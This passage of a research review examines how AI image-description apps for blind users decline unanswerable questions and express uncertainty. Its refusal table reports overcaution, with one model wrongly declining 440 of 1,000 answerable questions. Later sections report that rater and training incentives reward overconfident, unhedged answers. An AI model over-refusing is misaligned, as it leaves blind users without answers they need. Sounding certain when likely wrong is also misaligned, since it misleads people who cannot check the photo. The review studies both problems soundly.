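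Steering offered a better trade-off. The model declined 17 more of every 100 unanswerable questions but got 6 fewer of every 100 answerable ones right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harms assigned to wrong and missing answers in the threshold formula, since six lost answers matter much less for medicine doses than for shirt colours. The advantage over a simple self-check was small, though. LLaVA-1.6 did badly with every method, and even without steering it got fewer than four in ten answerable questions right.

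The benefit of steering also depended on why a question had no answer. On another test, a model got credit only if it both answered a solvable question and declined a matching unsolvable one. Steering raised LLaVA's score from 53.4% to 57.6% when the question didn't fit the image. When the correct option was missing from the list, steering raised the score from 24.6% to 30.2%, but a threshold on word probabilities reached 41.3%. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single internal signal controls abstention.

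That is a problem for describing blind people's photos. The researchers found their features using questions about swapped images, absent objects, false assumptions and missing options. Asking about an absent object is fairly similar to asking about something outside the frame, but none of the four question types involves blur, glare or darkness, so a developer would probably need to look for features again using photos with those flaws.

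### When the developer can only send prompts

A developer whose app runs on a commercial model usually can't use steering or He and Chen's training method. The app can still send the photo twice, first to ask whether it contains the answer and then, if it does, to ask the user's question.

He and Chen's results give a rough idea of what this would cost. Half of their questions were unanswerable, compared with 28.63% in VizWiz. The table applies their error rates to 1,000 questions with the VizWiz mix:

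| Model | Correct refusals | Mistaken refusals | Share of refusals that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 256 | 71 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 277 | 166 | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 282 | 440 | 61% |

The real numbers could be quite different, because blind people's photos have other flaws and nobody has shown that the error rates carry over to them. Still, the choice of model matters a great deal. All three models would decline most of the unanswerable questions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 would decline more than six times as many answerable ones as GPT-5.4 mini.

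If the answer to the first question is no, the app doesn't have to refuse. It could use any of the options described earlier, such as explaining what is missing, giving a guess with a warning or passing the photo to a volunteer.

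## Whether expressions of doubt change what blind users believe

A hedge is useful if it makes people doubt wrong descriptions more than right ones. In the main experiment with blind people, the wording of a hedge slightly changed their ratings of how much they trusted captions, but the researchers did not measure decisions. Experiments with sighted people have measured decisions and found larger effects, some of them harmful.

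### Six people who explained the mistakes away

MacLeod and colleagues showed six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with pictures captioned by Microsoft's software, in individual sessions of about an hour. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. The researchers told participants that a computer had written the captions, that some would be wrong, and that phrases such as "I'm not really sure but I think" indicated the software's confidence.

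Participants believed many of the wrong captions even when the captions expressed doubt. The caption that mistook Hillary Clinton for a skateboarder began "I am not really confident", and her tweet mentioned people who might say "our best days are behind us". To make sense of both, one woman supposed that the skateboarder was an older man, since she had seen people in their 90s do amazing things. In another tweet, the *New York Times* asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. The picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, one with his arm around the other, but the caption, also hedged, described a person holding a tennis racquet. One man concluded that the picture showed a tennis player and that "maybe she's gay".

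Another man wondered what a tennis racquet had to do with the story. He said he would understand if it turned out to be a beach ball or a badminton racquet. So he accepted that the caption could be wrong, but only about which piece of sports equipment was in the image.

The participants did hear the hedges. One woman found them funny, and another mocked the software for only *thinking* that a picture showed pasta and broccoli. The man who had wondered about the racquet called the confidence levels the least useful information he had heard, because most people would understand that a computer had written the captions. He seems to have taken each hedge as a reminder that a computer wrote the caption rather than as a sign of how reliable that particular caption was.

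Six people are too few to show how common this is. A tweet can be about almost anything, so it is easy to invent a connection. Someone holding a medicine bottle has less room to invent one, but also less reason to be suspicious, because "8 mg" is plausible on the label.

### Four ways to express the same doubt

For the larger experiment, MacLeod and colleagues recruited 100 blind and visually impaired people online and played them ten tweets with captions. Each person heard one of the four kinds of hedge described earlier, which were worded positively or negatively and used either words or percentages. Four captions fitted their tweets, four clashed with them, and two fell in between. In one of the clashes, a police tweet about a bank robber who had abandoned his pants had a caption describing a surfer in a skate park.

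When the researchers looked at the matching and mismatched captions separately, negative hedges, which stressed the chance of a mistake, made three statistically significant differences:

| Average rating | Positive hedge | Negative hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in mismatched captions (out of 3) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| How much mismatched captions helped people understand the image (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
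| How much matching captions helped people understand the image (out of 5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Negative hedges also made captions with low confidence scores seem more detailed (2.0 versus 1.8 out of 3). Trust in the captions as a whole averaged 3.9 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the groups. It also didn't matter whether people heard words or percentages.

MacLeod and colleagues call the pattern in the table ideal, because people relied less on captions that seemed wrong and more on those that seemed right. But two of the four matching captions contained mistakes. One, on a tweet asking for wildlife photos, described a pair of otters as a bear, and the other described basil as broccoli. The negative hedges made people slightly more sceptical of mistakes that already sounded odd but may have made plausible ones seem more helpful, which is a concern for errors such as a misread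 dose.

### How much so small an effect can support

The effect on trust was small (r = 0.17). If you picked one rating of a mismatched caption at random from each group, the rating from the positive group would show higher trust about 55% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The level of confidence mattered even less. Average trust was 1.96 out of 3 for the four captions with confidence scores between 5% and 25%, and 2.0 for the four with scores between 94% and 99%. This may be partly because of how the researchers measured trust. They asked people why they did or did not want to know more about an image, and trusting or distrusting the caption was only one of the possible reasons. That would keep most averages near the middle of the scale. Even so, listeners should trust a caption much less when they hear it is 95% likely to be wrong than when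 they hear it is 99% likely to be right, and the results show little sign of that.

The statistics are also a little generous. The reported figures imply that the tests treated 400 ratings as if 400 different people had given them, although each of the 100 participants rated four mismatched captions. A person's ratings tend to resemble each other, which weakens the evidence:

corrected test statistic = 3.37 ÷ √(1 + 3 × correlation between one person's ratings)

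With a correlation of 0.3, the test statistic is 2.4, still above the usual cut-off of 1.96, but with a correlation of 0.7 it falls to 1.9, just below the cut-off. The researchers also made about 20 comparisons on the matching and mismatched captions alone, so one would probably have looked significant by chance.

A bigger limitation is that no group heard captions without a hedge, so the experiment can compare two ways of expressing doubt but can't show that either is better than expressing none. In the groups that heard words, some negative phrases were also stronger than their positive counterparts ("absolutely no idea" against "only sort of confident"), so the framing alone may not have caused the difference.

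These results justify choosing "there's a 20% chance I'm wrong" over "there's an 80% chance I'm right", since the change has almost no downside. Reading out a doubtful dose and relying on the hedge to protect the listener would need stronger evidence. Nobody in the experiment had to act on a caption, and we can't infer from a drop of 0.2 on a three-point scale how many people would have phoned a pharmacist.

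The captions are now about ten years old, but users still struggle to apply general caution to a particular answer. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), a diary study of a newer app, reports that blind and low-vision users rated the trustworthiness of the app's answers at 3.75 out of 5 on average. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites research in which blind people who thought a recogniser was right were almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was right. One of Dey and colleagues' participants caught an AI's mistake in a measurement through knowledge of the subject, not because the AI had expressed doubt. *CANVAS* (2026), a paper on AI descriptions of art, leaves the effect of hedges on blind people's trust to future work.

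### When careful answers seem less believable

Huh and colleagues asked 20 blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people to rate answers that GPT-4V, Gemini and expert describers gave to VizWiz questions. Only some of the sighted raters saw the photo, and only some of the blind raters heard a short description of it.

Blind raters gave answers from GPT-4V, Gemini and the experts high marks for plausibility, with an average of 0.84 out of 1, but the answers differed in quality. On an automatic comparison with the crowdworkers' answers, GPT-4V scored 0.76, the experts 0.71 and Gemini 0.63. Sighted raters who could see the photo also rated Gemini's answers significantly less correct than the others.

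In interviews, the blind raters said that detail made an answer more convincing and that expressions of uncertainty made it less so. The answers from GPT-4V and the experts were more detailed, but they also expressed uncertainty more often, usually because the photo was poor. Gemini's answers were brief and rarely mentioned any problem with the photo, so they seemed about as plausible as the better answers from the other two sources.

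This gives developers who follow blind users' ratings a reason to remove hedges from their products' answers. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and blind raters score a confident answer at 0.9 and a hedged one at 0.7 (invented numbers). If the model hedges on 30 answers, including most of the wrong ones, its average score is 0.84. If it never hedges, its average is 0.90, because the raters can't tell which answers are wrong.

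Training can have the same effect unintentionally. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites an argument that training models on human feedback encourages overconfident answers because it penalises expressions of uncertainty. The problem extends beyond hedges. According to research cited in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, crowdworkers on a visual task gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their overreliance on AI.

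The incentive is not overwhelming. When Huh and colleagues asked people to rank whole answers, every group placed GPT-4V and the experts above Gemini, mostly because their answers contained more information. Blind raters found repeated remarks about blurry photos unnecessary unless the remarks explained why the model couldn't answer. One participant in *Say It My Way* wanted AI to be "very brutally honest" because its reputation depends on honesty.

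When developers test image descriptions, people who can see the photo should grade whether an answer is correct, and blind people should judge whether it is useful and easy to listen to. Asking blind people how plausible an answer sounds measures how convincing the model is, not whether it is correct.

### What people do with hedged text

Experiments on text have gone further, because researchers could check whether people ended up with the right answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 American crowdworkers, presumably nearly all sighted, eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four right and four wrong. In two of these groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge. One group's hedges were in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the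 other's were general, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with general hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Gave the right answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges raised participants' accuracy by about nine percentage points, mostly on questions the AI got wrong. (Poelitz and colleagues say this experiment showed no gain in accuracy, which doesn't match the published result.) General hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. First-person hedges also lowered participants' willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, which gives companies another reason to leave them out.

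Hedges have a cost when the answer is right. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If w is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, hedging helps overall when:

w × 8.4 > (1 − w) × 3.0

This is true when w is above about 26%, or about 43% for general hedges. These figures are rough and count a lost right answer as equal to a caught mistake, but they suggest that a system should hedge only when an answer has a substantial chance of being wrong. In the medicine bottle example, if the scores were calibrated, the system would hedge on the misread strength, which scored 0.55, but not on the drug's name, which scored 0.94.

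Hedging some answers might also make people trust the rest too much. One participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." The averages show no sign of this. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time and people in the general group 32.8%, compared with 33.0% for wrong answers in the group that never saw a hedge. But the experiment was short and its hedges were random, so people had no chance to learn to treat unhedged answers as safer. With a better system, they might learn to do so and then believe an unhedged answer that is wrong.

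There are several reasons why these results may not carry over to blind people and photos:

- **The participants could look things up.** People without the AI searched the internet for about 93% of the questions and did best of all. A blind person can't search the internet for what her own photo shows.
- **There were only two possible answers.** Someone who rejected a wrong "yes" automatically gave the right answer. A woman who rejects "8 mg" still doesn't know the strength.
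- **The AI was wrong half the time.** Caution pays off less with an app that is usually right.
- **Most people blamed the AI.** About 55% of those who saw hedges thought that the system couldn't find or understand the answer. Blind users often blame their own photos, as Adnin and Das found and *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) also reports, so they might hear a hedge as a comment on their photography.

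The exact phrase matters a great deal when people have to choose. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer after different openings:

| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| While there is some uncertainty, I would guess | 16% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
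| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

The figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements for each phrase, so small differences mean little. But the large ones are a reason for caution when turning confidence scores into words. MacLeod and colleagues used "I'm pretty sure" and "I'm not completely sure" for the same range of scores. Here, about half of the people relied on the answer when it came with a phrase close to the first, and nobody did with a phrase close to the second, though the word "maybe" probably contributed. Neither reaction would be right for the whole range, and "I'm not completely sure" could lead people to reject a guess that was more likely right than wrong.

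### Hedges in the right places and the wrong ones

People in the text experiments could at least read the question. Poelitz and colleagues tested a situation closer to a blind user's, in which people must judge an AI's work without seeing it. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a human partner who could see the finished pattern gave instructions, and GPT-4.1 chose and placed the pieces. Most of the 210 participants could not see the board. They read the conversation and decided whether to accept each move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or give a clearer instruction. All participants lived in the UK and reported no visual impairment.

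The researchers divided the participants into five groups. The last column is calculated from the study's figures, given that only 36% of the moves were right:

| What participants got | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Share of accepted moves that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 63% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56% |
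| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 46% |
| The description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 59% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 45% |

With only the original message, people accepted wrong moves as often as right ones, because the AI tended to repeat the partner's own vague words and gave them nothing to judge. A precise description of the chosen piece helped even without a hedge, because people could compare it with what the partner had asked for. The AI sounded about as confident to them with the description (85.7 out of 100) as without it (85.5), but they thought the AI was less likely to be right (67.3, compared with 77.6). For a blind user, the equivalent would be a detail she can compare with something she already knows, such as the shape of the bottle or the name of the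 doctor on the label.

Well-placed hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves much further, bringing it close to the level among people who could see the board. But the researchers placed those hedges using the correct answers, which no real system would have.

The fourth group got hedges that a real system could produce. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its probabilities were widely spread. On the moves in this study, that measure did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). The hedges made people more cautious but worse at telling right moves from wrong ones. Compared with the group that got the description alone, this group accepted 7 percentage points fewer wrong moves and 18 points fewer right ones.

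This is a strong argument for improving the score before the wording, although the fourth group's result is close to a worst case. Some scores discussed earlier separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.9 on short answers, and hedges based on them should produce results between those of the two hedged groups. The AI in this game was also wrong on nearly two-thirds of its moves, far more often than a good description app would be. Participants only said what they would do, because the recordings couldn't react to their choices.

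### A doubtful tone of voice

A doubtful tone can express uncertainty without adding words, but many blind people speed up the audio they listen to. *Toward Effective Communication of AI-Based Decisions in Assistive Tools* (Akter, Swaminathan and Kapadia, 2024) tested whether listeners can still hear doubt in sped-up speech. Six actors had each recorded three short sentences, such as "He is on a new medication", in both a confident and a doubtful voice. In online surveys, 151 visually impaired and 170 sighted people each heard all 36 recordings at one of four speeds and rated how confident the speaker sounded, from 1 to 5.

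Here are the average ratings from the visually impaired listeners, with the difference for sighted listeners in the last column:

| Speed | Confident voice | Doubtful voice | Difference | Difference, sighted listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.46 | 1.97 | 1.49 | 1.72 |
| 1.5 times | 3.68 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.67 |
| 2 times | 3.47 | 2.29 | 1.18 | 1.59 |
| 2.5 times | 3.38 | 2.23 | 1.16 | 1.14 |

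Visually impaired listeners recognised doubt about as well at 1.5 times normal speed as at normal speed, but significantly less well at double speed. Sighted listeners' recognition didn't drop until 2.5 times normal speed. This is surprising, because blind people often understand fast speech better than sighted people. Akter and colleagues suggest this is because blind listeners mostly practise with synthetic voices, while these recordings were of humans. Visually impaired people who normally speed up audio were better at recognising doubt than those who don't.

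At ordinary speaking rates, double speed is about 300 words a minute. The cue was weaker at that speed, but the two voices still sounded clearly different. Faster speech was also harder to understand. Each person had to write down one sentence, and the share of visually impaired listeners who got it completely right fell from 56% at normal speed to 17% at the fastest. An assistant that relies on tone to express doubt should probably limit its speed when doing so, or add a spoken hedge.

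The study measured how the speaker sounded, not whether listeners believed the sentence. One can change without the other. In the puzzle game, a precise description made people doubt the AI's moves without making the AI sound less confident. The actors also expressed doubt over a whole sentence, whereas a description app would usually need to express doubt about a single number, and a hesitation on "eight" lasts a fraction of a second.

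Slowing down only the doubtful words may be a more robust method. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) tested this with speech transcripts read aloud, and people found more of the errors when the audio slowed where the software was unsure. A screen reader could in principle do the same with image descriptions if it received confidence scores with the text.

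### Whether people stop hearing hedges

People will probably tune out a hedge they hear all the time, as many designers worry, but the evidence above doesn't establish this. Some participants in the first Twitter study found the hedges useless, and some of Huh and colleagues' blind raters found repeated remarks about image quality tiresome. These complaints don't show that anyone ignored the warnings, since a person can be irritated by a warning and still act on it.

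None of the experiments in this section measured how the effect of a hedge changes over weeks of use. Kim and colleagues put hedges on half of the answers and still found an effect, but their participants answered only eight questions in about 20 minutes, and the paper notes that people may behave differently when they use a system repeatedly. The closest to a repeated test with blind people is *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, in which 12 people identified the same products twice with an app that replied "Don't know" when its confidence was low. On the second attempt they decided faster and were less certain that the app was right, but they didn't find significantly more of its mistakes. The app withheld uncertain answers instead of hedging them, and two attempts are too few to show a habit forming.

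People might ignore hedges for two reasons, which need different remedies. One is fatigue, when a familiar phrase stops attracting attention even though it is informative. A designer could respond by varying the wording or using a sound. The other is learning, when people check hedged descriptions, find that nearly all of them are right, and sensibly stop checking.

With current confidence scores, the bigger problem may be that users learn to disregard hedges. Poelitz and colleagues calculated what would happen if their AI models hedged on the more uncertain half of their moves. Depending on the model, the hedges would cover 57% to 68% of the wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones. If an app with hedges of that quality was wrong about 10% of the time, only 12% to 16% of its hedged descriptions would be wrong, so a user who checked them would usually find no error. Poelitz and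 colleagues also cite an experiment in which the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance of an AI's answers more than its stated confidence did. Finding that hedged descriptions are usually right would therefore probably influence users more than the hedges themselves.

A fixed prefix such as "Appears to be" is the extreme case, and varying the wording would make it less tedious but no more informative.

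People may stop checking hedged descriptions because they tire of the hedges or because they learn that the hedges are unreliable. To find out which, researchers could give blind people the same app for a month, with hedges on 5% of descriptions for some, 30% for others and 100% for the rest. They would add a few harmless mistakes, such as the wrong flavour of soup, and compare how often people checked hedged descriptions in the first and last weeks. If even people with rare, accurate hedges stopped checking, the cause would be fatigue. If only people with frequent, inaccurate hedges stopped, they would have learned that the hedges were unreliable.
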